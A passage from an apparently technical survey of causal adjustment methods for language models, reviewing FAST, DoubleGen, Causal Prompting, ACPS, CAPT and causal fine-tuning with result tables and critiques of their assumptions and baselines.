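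Exposure bias is the simpler explanation for any benefit from randomizing the preceding words. In training, a generator sees only correct earlier words, but in use it sees its own, including its mistakes. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that this mismatch causes a limited loss of quality, which did not seem to build up as the text grew. Training on random earlier words could make a generator less sensitive to its own errors, whether or not there is a confounder.

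The gains are small. On the news and broadcast dataset ACE2004, random context words raised F1 from 84.96 to 85.44, and shuffled orders raised it to 85.28. Across eight datasets, random words added between 0.06 and 1.05 points, about half a point on average, and shuffled orders added between 0.01 and 0.43. All sixteen differences are positive, so chance alone probably doesn't explain them. But the researchers chose which entities to augment separately for each dataset, which gave the method an advantage over the baseline.

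They also attacked the models in two ways. In one attack, the output starts with several random words and the model has to continue from there. In the other, the output starts with four of the correct entities in random order, and only the remaining entities are scored.

| Attack and dataset | F1 without the method | F1 with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, ACE2004 | 84.96 → 81.75 (−3.21) | 85.44 → 83.67 (−1.77) |
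| Random words, CADEC | 70.94 → 68.67 (−2.27) | 71.60 → 70.64 (−0.96) |
| Random words, CoNLL2003 | 93.08 → 92.39 (−0.69) | 93.14 → 92.88 (−0.26) |
| Random order, ACE2004 | 93.28 → 91.67 (−1.61) | 92.66 → 91.54 (−1.12) |
| Random order, CADEC | 92.06 → 90.43 (−1.63) | 92.60 → 91.68 (−0.92) |
| Random order, CoNLL2003 | 98.45 → 96.86 (−1.59) | 98.25 → 96.85 (−1.40) |

The method cuts the damage from random words by roughly half or more. But the attack closely resembles the extra training examples, which also put a random word in front of an entity, so the augmented model has trained on similar inputs and the baseline has not. For random orders, the smaller losses on ACE2004 and CoNLL2003 are misleading because the augmented model starts from a lower score and ends up no better than the baseline. A fairer test would use the kind of sentences that motivated the method, in which an entity appears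 without the words that usually appear with it.

### Control codes that no longer follow from the article

FAST, the headline system of Chai and colleagues, has a more plausible confounder, the article. The article influences both the headline length an editor chooses and what the headline says, and it exists before either. The input of interest is the control code, "short" or "long".

However, the generator also takes the article as input, and conditioning on the article blocks the backdoor path. If the article is the only confounder, p(headline | article, code) is already the causal quantity, and reweighting the combinations of article and code does not change it. The code records whether the headline exceeds 55 characters, so a model that fitted the data perfectly would never generate a long headline for the code "short". The control accuracy of 64.1% for codes that differ from the original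 headline's length must therefore come from a poor fit to rare combinations, not from learning the wrong distribution. More training on those combinations can still help a network with limited data and capacity.

Chai and colleagues try two ways of providing it. The first is inverse-propensity resampling. They train a classifier to estimate the probability of each code given the article, then resample the training set, weighting each example by one over the probability of its code. An article with an estimated 80% chance of a long headline gets a weight of 1.25 if its headline is long and 5 if it is short.

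The second, which gives the system its name (feedback-aware self-training), writes the missing examples:

1. Train a generator on the original data with control codes.
2. For each article, generate an output for every code that the original output does not have.
3. Let a classifier or a rule determine the attribute of each new output, and discard those that do not match their code.
4. Train again on the original examples and the remaining new ones.

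Besides headlines, the experiments cover the next sentence of a meta-review (a summary of the reviews of a conference paper) and search advertisements, each with nine categories as codes. The training sets contain about 89,000 headlines, 5,244 meta-review sentences and 6.6 million advertisements. All the systems below use BART. GeDi+x, a variant of GeDi that also uses the context, steers the word probabilities during generation without changing the training data.

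| Task and score | Control codes only | GeDi+x | Resampling | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, control accuracy | 78.0 | 82.7 | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-L | 27.1 | 27.0 | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| Meta-reviews, control accuracy | 76.5 | 83.7 | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| Meta-reviews, ROUGE-L | 18.4 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Advertisements, control accuracy | 68.1 | 77.9 | 70.1 | 80.5 |
| Advertisements, ROUGE-L | 26.2 | 26.1 | 25.8 | 26.5 |

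FAST improves control on all three tasks without lowering ROUGE. GeDi+x does equally well on headlines, but its steering is slow. On the advertisements, it generated 8 texts per second, compared with 150 for FAST. However, FAST takes longer to train, 85 hours compared with 30.

The headline test does test the models under distribution shift, because its references come from 103 students who wrote short and long headlines for the same articles without seeing the originals, so length no longer depends on the article. FAST follows the code more often than the baseline on this test, but its ROUGE-L is the same, so its headlines are no closer to what people wrote.

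Resampling had much less effect, partly because it repeats examples. When Chai and colleagues drew 10,000 headlines without repetition, control rose from 71.9% to 74.2% with no significant loss in ROUGE, a larger gain than the one point on the full set. The propensity estimates are probably also a problem. On meta-reviews, the classifier correctly predicted the category of 60% of its training examples but only 33% of held-out ones, so it had memorised part of the training set. Its probabilities on that set would then be too extreme, and mislabelled sentences would get large weights because their labels look improbable.

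The ablation of FAST resembles that of Hu and Li's model, where sampling the confounder independently was not enough either. Without the filter in step 3, every article still occurs with every code, so code and article are independent. Yet control accuracy falls by 9 points on headlines, 7 on meta-reviews and 12 on advertisements. That puts it below the baseline on headlines, at 73%, and about level with it on advertisements. Accuracy falls because the first generator often fails to follow an unusual code, so the text it produces is paired with an incorrect code. The filter discards 38% of the new headlines, which would otherwise teach the second generator that "short" can go with a long headline.

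On meta-reviews and advertisements, the same classifier filters the new examples and scores the final outputs, which could favour FAST. Two results suggest that most of the gain is real, at least on meta-reviews. When a much weaker classifier filtered the examples and the original one scored the outputs, control still reached 86.1% on meta-reviews and 76.6% on advertisements. Human judges, who labelled only advertisements, found the requested category in 58.4% of FAST's texts and 52.1% of the baseline's, a gain about half as large as the one measured by the classifier.

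FAST assumes that every code suits every context. This is true of headline lengths but not of meta-review categories such as "rebuttal process", because some papers have no rebuttal to describe. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that forcing the generator to write such a sentence may produce false statements. Generated examples can supply combinations of code and context that are missing from the data, but these examples are the first generator's guesses.

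### DoubleGen's two auxiliary models

Resampling relies on a model of the input given the confounders, and FAST relies on a model of the output. *DoubleGen* (Luedtke and Fukumizu, 2025) combines a model of each kind so that an error in one does less harm. It aims to generate outcomes as they would have been if everyone had received a certain intervention x*. For example, it could generate the medical records a population would have had if everyone had received a treatment that doctors in fact reserved for sicker patients.

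The data must include every confounder z and satisfy the overlap condition for x*. The observed outcome of those who did receive x* must also be the one that the intervention would have produced. DoubleGen then fits two auxiliary models. The propensity model estimates the weight w(z) = 1/p(x* | z). The outcome model draws a substitute outcome ŷ for a case with confounders z under x*. If ℓ is the ordinary training loss, which for a language model is the negative log-probability of the text, the new loss for one example is

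w(z) · 1[x = x*] · (ℓ(y) − ℓ(ŷ)) + ℓ(ŷ),

where 1[x = x*] is 1 if the case received the intervention and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that the outcome model is correct. Then among cases with the same z that received x*, the substitute ŷ has the same distribution as the real y. The difference in brackets averages to zero whatever the weights are, and the last term averages to the right loss. Suppose instead that the propensity model is correct. Then w(z) · 1[x = x*] averages to 1 for each z, so the two terms with ŷ cancel and the inverse-propensity loss remains. This property is called double robustness. In general, the error for a given z is

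(1 − w(z) p(x* | z)) · (m̂(z) − m(z)),

where m(z) is the true average loss and m̂(z) the outcome model's. It is zero if either factor is zero, and small if both are fairly small.

The same algebra applies to the share of texts that mention food. In the review example, a wrong outcome model might ignore the category and predict that 82% of positive reviews mention food, and a wrong propensity model might give both categories a 50% chance of a positive review.

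| Outcome model | Propensity model | Outcome model alone | Weights alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong | Right | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| Right | Wrong | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 82% | 82% | 82% |

With both models wrong in this way, the combination gives back the plain conditional.

### What DoubleGen guarantees

Luedtke and Fukumizu prove that, with high probability for a finite number n of examples, the generator's excess loss is at most a constant times the sum of three main terms: the excess loss of the best generator in the chosen class, a term for the complexity of that class, and the product of the two auxiliary models' squared errors. If each model's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), the product of the squared errors shrinks like 1/n, at least as fast as the complexity term. DoubleGen splits the data in half and applies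 the auxiliary models fitted on each half to the other, so that no auxiliary model is applied to the examples it was fitted to.

For a language model, the excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true interventional distribution to the generator's, so the bound covers whole texts, not only an average effect. None of the systems in the previous sections has a comparable guarantee whose conditions fit its own network. But the constant factor grows exponentially with the length of the text, because it contains the inverse of the smallest possible probability at each token. Even under the generous assumption that every possible token has a probability of at least 1%, one part of the constant would be 4 × 10⁴⁰ for a text of 20 tokens. The bound therefore describes behavior in the limit but is useless as a numerical estimate. Luedtke and Fukumizu point to other bounds that shrink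 more slowly with n but may behave much better for long texts. They also prove that, under further conditions, their image generators learn at nearly the best possible rate, but they leave the matching result for language models open.

### Reviews as if every product had been treated

The language experiment uses Amazon reviews and a synthetic intervention, so the right answer is known. Luedtke and Fukumizu first estimated how the product's category and five other features predict whether a review comes from a verified purchase. They then exaggerated this dependence, made the intervention much rarer, and drew at random which products received it. Products that received the intervention kept their verified reviews, and the others got the text of randomly chosen unverified reviews. Held-out verified reviews show what the texts would look like if every product had received the intervention.

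Only 3.5% of the training examples did, so the weights are large. Their formula gives a product with a 90% chance of a verified review a propensity of 1.6% and a weight of 62, and one with an 80% chance a weight of 308. They capped the estimated weights at 1,000.

The fine-tuned model is Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. The baseline is trained on only the treated reviews, without adjustment. MAUVE measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close the distribution of generated texts is to that of real ones. The last column shows the error in the distribution of star ratings, in stars.

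| Training method | Auxiliary models | Perplexity | MAUVE | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | None | 19.9 | 0.72 | 0.036 |
| Outcome model alone | Right | 19.8 | 0.81 | 0.017 |
| Weights alone | Right | 19.8 | 0.82 | 0.005 |
| DoubleGen | Both right | 19.8 | 0.83 | 0.017 |
| DoubleGen | Outcome wrong | 19.8 | 0.82 | 0.017 |
| DoubleGen | Propensity wrong | 19.8 | 0.82 | 0.012 |
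| DoubleGen | Both wrong | 19.9 | 0.82 | 0.017 |

Adjustment clearly helps on this test population, which is the one the formula describes. The effect is clearest for books, which were less likely to receive the intervention. "Book" or "books" occurs in 4.2% of the test reviews and 4.4% of DoubleGen's, but in only 0.24% of the unadjusted model's. This difference barely affects perplexity, presumably because so few reviews are about books. Luedtke and Fukumizu conclude from the similarity of most generated reviews that there was little confounding.

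The experiment is weak evidence for double robustness. Weights alone did about as well as DoubleGen, and better on ratings. DoubleGen scored almost the same with two wrong models as with two right ones, so the deliberate mistakes were too mild to matter. The image experiment, which generates celebrity faces as if everyone were smiling, is a harder test. When the outcome model was fitted only to dark-haired people, using it alone nearly doubled the distance to the target distribution compared with no adjustment (1.90 against 1.00). DoubleGen reduced the distance to 0.86.

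DoubleGen generates texts for one fixed intervention, while *GDR-learners* (Melnychuk, 2025) develops similar training for outcomes conditional on a case's characteristics. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) extends double robustness to interventions with more than two values and, unlike DoubleGen, targets mechanisms that stay the same across environments. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies double robustness to a different task, aligning language models.

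### What the methods need and what they promise

| Method | What the data must contain | What follows if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Random words and orders | Sentences and their entities | Less sensitivity to unusual beginnings; no result about p(y \| do(x)) |
| Resampling by propensity | The context and the attribute of each output | Attribute and context become independent; the target p(y \| context, code) stays the same |
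| FAST | The same, and a way to recognise the attribute | Each context occurs with more codes; no theorem about the output |
| DoubleGen | All confounders, the intervention and the outcome | Convergence to p(y \| do(x*)) if either auxiliary model is right |

Methods that require more to be measured give stronger guarantees. Zhang and colleagues' method needs only an ordinary training set, but it gives no causal guarantee. DoubleGen has a theorem because it requires every confounder to be in the data, and its two models protect only against errors in using those variables. If a confounder is missing, the result is still wrong even when both models fit the observed data perfectly.

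### Shifts that the weights cannot detect

Missing variables also limit weighting when the goal is to predict on new data rather than estimate a causal effect. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) consider labelled texts from one population and unlabelled texts from another. The standard correction uses a model to weight each labelled text by how common it is in the new population relative to the original one. Adding a second model, which predicts the loss, makes the correction doubly robust. But both models work from a numerical representation of the text, so they can correct only for differences that the representation captures.

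In the review example, reweighting fails if nobody recorded the category, because the weights can then depend only on sentiment and all positive reviews get the same weight. Food reviews therefore still make up 82% of the positive reviews, however much the mix of categories has changed.

Lin and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-4.1 by using competition mathematics problems, which the model had probably seen in training, to estimate its performance on altered versions. The doubly robust estimate overstated performance on problems with superficial changes, such as new numbers, and overstated it more on problems with a new underlying logic. With most of the smaller models used to compute the weights, the original problems and those with new logic appeared to overlap almost perfectly, so these weights did not capture the difference that affected GPT-4.1's performance.

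Their remedy adds a penalty for the worst case, and its size depends on how strongly the user assumes the missing variables affect the weights and the loss. In training, a moderate penalty improved predictions on new data over the plain doubly robust loss, but a large one made them worse. These tests used linear models that output a score or a label, although the theory also covers text generation. The best assumed strength was about 0.8 for rating the emotional tone of sentences and 0.06 for detecting hate speech on a different website. In the emotional tone test, the two populations differed in what the writers had intended. A setting that suits one shift may therefore be far too cautious for another.

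## Adjusting large language models through their prompts

Reweighting, like the methods before it, needs access to the training data or the network, and both are often unavailable for a large pretrained model. Nobody can sort the model's training texts by every confounder that might matter, most of those confounders were never measured, and companies often keep the weights private. Someone who can only write prompts and read the answers therefore cannot compute the backdoor sum over z, so several researchers have used front-door adjustment instead.

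### Front-door adjustment

This method needs no measured confounder, but it does need a mediator M that carries the whole effect of X on Y. If U is the hidden confounder, the graph has the arrows U → X, U → Y, X → M and M → Y. The conditions are:

- M lies on every directed path from X to Y.
- No backdoor path from X to M is open.
- X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y.

The only backdoor path from X to M is X ← U → Y ← M. Y is a collider there, so p(m | do(x)) = p(m | x). The only backdoor path from M to Y is M ← X ← U → Y, which X blocks, so backdoor adjustment gives p(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ p(y | m, x′) p(x′). Since X affects Y only through M, we can chain the two effects:

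p(y | do(x)) = Σ_m p(m | x) Σ_x′ p(y | m, x′) p(x′).

Here x is the value we set, while x′ ranges over all inputs in the population. Every value of the mediator must also be possible with every input, which is another overlap condition.

In a variant of the review example, nobody has recorded the category, and sentiment affects mentions of food only through the length of the review. Half of the reviews are positive.

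| Sentiment and length | Share of reviews with that sentiment | Texts that mention food |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, long | 20% | 84% |
| Positive, short | 80% | 64% |
| Negative, long | 80% | 36% |
| Negative, short | 20% | 16% |

Food appears in 68% of positive reviews and 32% of negative ones. Averaged over the two sentiments, it appears in 60% of long reviews and 40% of short ones. Front-door adjustment therefore gives 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44% for do(positive) and 56% for do(negative), whereas the plain conditional percentages wrongly suggest that positive sentiment makes food more likely to appear.

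The adjustment comes entirely from the inner sum. If we fix x′ at x, the formula becomes Σ_m p(m | x) p(y | m, x), which equals p(y | x), or 68% for positive reviews.

### Causal Prompting

*Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as X, the model's answer as Y, and biases from pretraining as the hidden confounder. The mediator is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning the model writes before its answer.

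A prompt and its answer may have no confounder. The model's weights are fixed before a user types a question, and they do not influence what the user asks. Sampling answers to a chosen prompt is therefore already an experiment on the model and needs no adjustment. The adjustment formula makes more sense if we treat the model as a stand-in for its training texts, where a confounder could have influenced both questions and answers.

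The method works as follows:

1. The model writes 40 chains of thought for the question.
2. An encoder turns each chain into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into eight groups. The chain nearest the centre represents its group, and the group's share of the 40 chains estimates p(m | x).
3. For each representative, the system finds training questions on which the model made a similar mistake. It shows the model the wrong and the corrected reasoning for these, and asks it ten times to improve the representative and give an answer. The shares of the ten answers estimate p(y | do(m)).
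4. The system multiplies the two estimates, adds up the products for each answer, and picks the answer with the largest total.

Step 3 should average over all inputs x′, but the test question stays in every prompt and only the worked examples change. A true average would require the model to answer a question about glue sticks using reasoning about jewellery prices, so the overlap condition fails almost completely.

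Zhang and colleagues justify the step as a prompting version of the normalized weighted geometric mean, but they select the most similar examples rather than a representative sample. Choosing examples at random would be closer to the formula, but with Llama 3 8B it lowered accuracy on algebra problems from the MATH benchmark from 62.8% to 53.0%. Relevant corrections seem to help more than approximating the average does.

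### Reasoning sketches and a choice of adjustment

*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the reasoning and adds a second graph. Its system, ACPS, has the model write sketches such as "glue stick → adults → office" instead of full sentences.

The first graph is the front-door graph above. The second is for tasks with external knowledge E, such as questions that come with Wikipedia passages. E influences both the question and the reasoning, which opens a backdoor path between them. Conditional front-door adjustment blocks this path by conditioning on E:

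p(y | do(x)) = Σ_e p(e) Σ_m p(m | x, e) Σ_x′ p(y | m, x′, e) p(x′ | e).

A small classifier, DistilBERT, chooses the adjustment by sorting questions into three styles of reasoning. Arithmetic and algebra get the standard formula, and questions that combine several pieces of information get the conditional one. For specialist and factual questions, the choice depends on whether external knowledge is available. Li and colleagues took this classifier unchanged from earlier work, which used it to pick a style of sketch. It was never trained to check causal conditions, and the style of a question is poor evidence about hidden confounders.

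The choice does not affect the calculation, because ACPS keeps the passages fixed in the prompt, so p(e) is the same for every answer and cannot change which answer is chosen. Li and colleagues also drop the sum over x′, arguing that the question is constant because nobody intervenes on it. This contradicts the do(x) on the left side of their equation, and it removes the step that makes the adjustment work. Without that sum, the formula reduces to Σ_m p(m | x) p(y | m, x), which is the ordinary conditional probability of y given x.

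To estimate it, ACPS samples nine sketches, one at each temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 (a higher temperature makes the output more random). It sorts them into four groups and prompts the model for three improved answers per group. In an example question about where adults use glue sticks, the groups contained three, three, two and one sketches. "Office" was one of the three answers in the first group and two of the three in the second, for a total of 3/9 × 1/3 + 3/9 × 2/3 = 0.33. "At school" scored 0.15 and "classroom" 0.11, so the system answered "office".

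These weights are rough because they are based on only nine sketches. Even if all nine came from the same distribution, an estimate of a true share of one third would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and the sketches come from different distributions because each was generated at a different temperature.

### Gains over voting

The obvious competitor is self-consistency, introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). It samples many chains of thought and takes the most common answer. This averages over the reasoning and so estimates p(y | x), as the simplified formula in ACPS does.

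Li and colleagues tested Ministral-3B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 on seven benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-3.5 on six of them.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | Causal Prompting | ACPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.8 | 62.0 | 84.2 | 81.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 45.5 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 48.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.7 | 67.3 | 78.0 | 74.9 |
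| StrategyQA (implicit steps) | 58.8 | 72.8 | 74.0 | 84.5 |
| HotpotQA (several passages) | 40.5 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 61.3 |
| Symmetric FEVER (fact checking) | 47.1 | 54.6 | 77.1 | 79.5 |

ACPS beats self-consistency on all six, but Causal Prompting beats ACPS on the first three. With Llama, ACPS leads Causal Prompting by 10 points on GSM8K. The GPT-3.5 scores on the seventh benchmark, MuSiQue, are inconsistent. ACPS has an exact-match score of 77.0 and an average F1 of 67.2, but every exact match has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 cannot be lower than the exact-match score. The test sets may also have been small. Several Ministral scores, such as 33.33, 44.44 and 55.56, look like percentages of a small number of questions, and Li and colleagues call for larger tests.

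The baselines are a bigger worry. For self-consistency with GPT-3.5, Zhang and colleagues measured 80.2% on GSM8K and 78.6% on Symmetric FEVER, whereas the baselines used to evaluate ACPS were 62.0% and 54.6%. Against the higher figures, the lead of ACPS shrinks from about 20 points to 1.3 on GSM8K and from 25 to 0.9 on Symmetric FEVER. On HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues' figure is the lower one (41.6% against 54.7%). Prompts, question samples and answer-extraction rules could all contribute, but differences this large make it hard to know how much ACPS adds.

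GSM8K also has little room left for improvement. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) measured 94.6% accuracy for GPT-4 with no special method.

### Equal cost

Causal Prompting generates 40 chains and 80 improved answers per question, while its self-consistency baseline used 40 votes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the two on Llama 3 with equal computation, giving self-consistency up to 100 votes. Causal Prompting was more accurate and kept improving with more computation, while self-consistency levelled off. To limit computation, they apply the adjustment only when the leading answer's share of votes falls below a threshold. The main results use the best threshold for each model and dataset, which favours the method. On the language-understanding tasks, adjusting every answer lowered accuracy substantially, because the pairs of wrong and corrected reasoning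 led the model to reverse correct answers.

ACPS requires less computation, with 21 short generations per question and typically fewer than three reasoning steps, compared with more than six for ordinary chains of thought on HotpotQA. But its comparison at equal token budgets includes only Causal Prompting and two versions of ACPS, so it is unknown whether ACPS beats voting with the same token budget.

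If Causal Prompting outperforms voting with the same amount of compute, causal adjustment may not be the reason. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) found self-consistency "remarkably competitive" with more elaborate strategies once the comparison accounted for compute. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) found that more sophisticated strategies can exceed the performance ceiling of simple ones. Causal Prompting may exceed it because the model can use relevant corrections to revise its reasoning.

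The ablations support this explanation, though not uniformly. With a single group of sketches, ACPS no longer sums over reasoning and only revises one sketch, yet it still scored 77.3% on GSM8K and 76.9% on Symmetric FEVER, far above its self-consistency baseline. In Causal Prompting, a single group did slightly better than voting on GSM8K (83.4% against 82.4%) but much worse on MATH (44.1% against 56.6%), so diverse reasoning clearly matters there.

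Zhang and colleagues also removed the weights and counted all 80 answers equally, which lowered accuracy on MATH to 45.1%. They attribute the drop to a damaged front-door estimate. But equal counting gives a group with one unusual chain as many votes as a group with fifteen. The weights only restore the original frequencies, which ordinary voting also preserves.

### Adversarial tests

Causal Prompting has better evidence of robustness than most generators in earlier sections. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on sentiment analysis, inference between sentences and fact checking, using both original and adversarial data. One adversarial change adds an opinion with the opposite sentiment about another aspect of a product. The worked examples came only from the original data.

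| Model and task | Original data: voting → Causal Prompting | Adversarial data: voting → Causal Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, sentiment | 80.6 → 79.8 | 73.5 → 78.7 |
| Llama 3, inference | 76.2 → 76.7 | 57.2 → 58.6 |
| Llama 3, fact checking | 93.4 → 95.4 | 79.1 → 82.3 |
| GPT-3.5, sentiment | 79.9 → 82.3 | 71.8 → 79.0 |
| GPT-3.5, inference | 76.9 → 80.7 | 56.1 → 62.5 |
| GPT-3.5, fact checking | 91.0 → 94.6 | 78.6 → 82.5 |

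The gain is larger on the adversarial data in all six rows, though for Llama 2 this is true only of sentiment. A general improvement would not necessarily produce this pattern. But the ablations cover only mathematics and questions about several passages, so they do not show whether the causal weighting or the revision made the models more robust.

Li and colleagues tested ACPS on altered HotpotQA passages. Replacing one piece of evidence with unrelated text lowered the score of ACPS by 23.6 points, Causal Prompting by 22.5 and self-consistency by 26.2. Shuffling the evidence lowered the ACPS score by only 1.1 points, but it raised the score of plain chain-of-thought prompting by 12, which suggests the comparison is noisy. Neither change reverses a correlation the model might have learned in pretraining.

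### Does the reasoning carry the whole effect?

Front-door adjustment requires the question to affect the answer only through the written reasoning. The architecture does not guarantee this, since each token of the answer can depend on every earlier token, including those in the question. *CausalFlip* (2026) points out that each step of the reasoning also depends on the question.

Fu and colleagues tested the assumption with two interventions. They replaced the reasoning with random reasoning while keeping the question, and separately added a misleading hint to the question while keeping the reasoning. They call the result an ideal causal chain if the first intervention significantly lowers accuracy and the second does not. Ordinary language models showed an ideal causal chain in 9 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, and models trained to reason at length did in 19 of 30.

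Random reasoning cut GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 81.6% to 4.0%, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. GPT-3.5 lost almost all its accuracy on GSM8K, so the assumption is more plausible for that model and benchmark. Both prompting papers use this combination. Random text may understate how much a model relies on sensible reasoning, because the model can ignore obvious nonsense.

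Front-door adjustment requires more than even the ideal chain. GPT-4 met the ideal-chain standard on ProofWriter, a logic benchmark, although its accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 62.6%, so most of its correct answers evidently did not depend on the reasoning. Agreement between reasoning and answer is also not enough. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that a model can reach the same answer by a shortcut from the input.

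The reasoning must also share no hidden cause with the answer. An earlier paper by the same group, *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024), suggests that models sometimes reach an answer internally and then write reasoning to fit it. Zhang and colleagues concede that the hidden confounder may influence the reasoning, but they leave that arrow out of their graph because models often reason well and go wrong only in the last step. Their procedure also breaks the first condition. The model is given the question again when it revises a chain, so the question affects the answer without passing through the original reasoning. The mediator graph is still used, for example in *FACT-E* (2026), which evaluates the quality of reasoning.

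### Fine-tuning with random names

When a model's weights are open, fine-tuning can target a correlation more directly. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic and causal-inference problems. Their method, CAPT, uses GPT-4o-mini to find the events in a problem, such as "husbands set the alarm", and replaces them with random capital letters in both training and testing, so the model cannot rely on associations with alarms.

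Gui and Ji describe CAPT as similar in spirit to backdoor adjustment. In their graph, however, the problem's logical structure S influences both the text X and the answer Y, so the useful path X ← S → Y is a backdoor path, and adjusting for S would block it. CAPT is better understood as enforcing a known invariance, since renaming events does not change what follows logically.

The tests use familiar events, swapped events that contradict common sense, and random strings. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, then with CAPT. All models also learned to write out their reasoning.

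| Benchmark and training data | Familiar | Swapped | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (logic), 100 examples | 99.5 → 87.5 | 70.8 → 82.5 | 79.0 → 81.0 |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data | 100.0 → 99.5 | 74.0 → 93.0 | 83.8 → 96.8 |
| CLadder (causal inference), 100 examples | 68.0 → 76.0 | 68.9 → 78.0 | 62.7 → 69.4 |
| CLadder, 90% of the data | 95.4 → 93.1 | 95.7 → 94.6 | 88.1 → 88.6 |

When events were swapped on PrOntoQA, more data hardly helped ordinary fine-tuning, and CAPT scored 19 points higher. On CLadder, CAPT helped only when data was scarce. Swapping events barely affected the ordinary model there, so CAPT had little spurious correlation to remove. Gui and Ji state that CAPT reduces performance on familiar events by at most 3%, but with 100 PrOntoQA examples, performance fell by 12 points.

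### Fine-tuning with a front-door average

*Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the inner sum that the prompting methods lose. Its model is a classifier built on BERT that is far smaller than current language models and does not generate text. The model compares a frozen copy of BERT with the fine-tuned one to learn the features they share, C, which should be stable. A second set, Φ, comes from the word embeddings and should capture superficial cues. To classify a text, the model combines the text's C with the Φ of other texts in the same batch and averages the predictions over 20 shuffles.

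In one experiment, strings such as "amazon.xxx" in a review matched its sentiment label 90% of the time in the training data and less often in the test data. The scores are F1.

| Method | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.1 | 64.8 | 51.4 | 37.8 |
| Weight averaging | 91.3 | 80.3 | 69.6 | 58.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 90.6 | 80.3 | 70.1 | 59.7 | 49.2 |
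| The same features without the average | 90.0 | 71.3 | 52.7 | 34.0 | 15.1 |
| Stable features only | 91.1 | 78.9 | 66.8 | 54.6 | 42.3 |

A causal adjustment should produce this pattern, with a small loss on familiar data and a gain that grows with the shift. The ablation also isolates the effect of the average, which raises the score from 15.1 to 49.2 in the last column. But a model that had fully removed the correlation would score about the same in every column, and this one loses 41 points.

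Weight averaging, which combines the network's weights from several points in training and uses no causal graph, scores within two points of causal fine-tuning in every column of the results table. In another test, with a planted link between labels and common words such as "the", weight averaging did better, scoring 62.9 against 58.4 on Yelp reviews at 10% agreement. When Yu and colleagues made the planted signal four or eight times as strong, causal fine-tuning took a small lead on Amazon reviews. With enough training data, causal fine-tuning lost its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

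## Do causal features transfer better? A test on sixteen tabular tasks

Yu and colleagues tested causal fine-tuning on correlations they had planted themselves, so they knew in advance which ones would change. Most of the systems in the previous sections also rely on a broader belief that causal relationships transfer better than other correlations under shifts that nobody designed. The most extensive direct test of this belief uses tables instead of text. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models trained only on likely causes of an outcome with models trained on every available feature. They found no task on which the causes alone transferred better.

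### Sixteen tasks and how the features were sorted

In each task, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a row of data. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. A wider set, the arguably causal features, adds those that plausibly influence the outcome or that both influence it and are influenced by it.

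| Outcome to predict | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Public health coverage | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| College completion | 118 | 34 | 11 |
| Correct answer in an online lesson | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
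| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Lead in children's blood | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Use of medical services | 218 | 129 | 20 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 |

For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin therapy can also cause weight gain. Five tasks also have anti-causal features, which the outcome influences. High blood pressure is an anti-causal feature for diabetes.

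The domains are groups of people or institutions. For income, the models trained on other parts of the United States and made predictions for New England. For unemployment, the new domain was people without a high-school diploma, and for hypertension it was people who were overweight or obese.

Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison, including tree ensembles such as XGBoost, neural networks and methods designed for new domains. They chose the settings by accuracy in the training domains.

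### Accuracy at home and in the new domain

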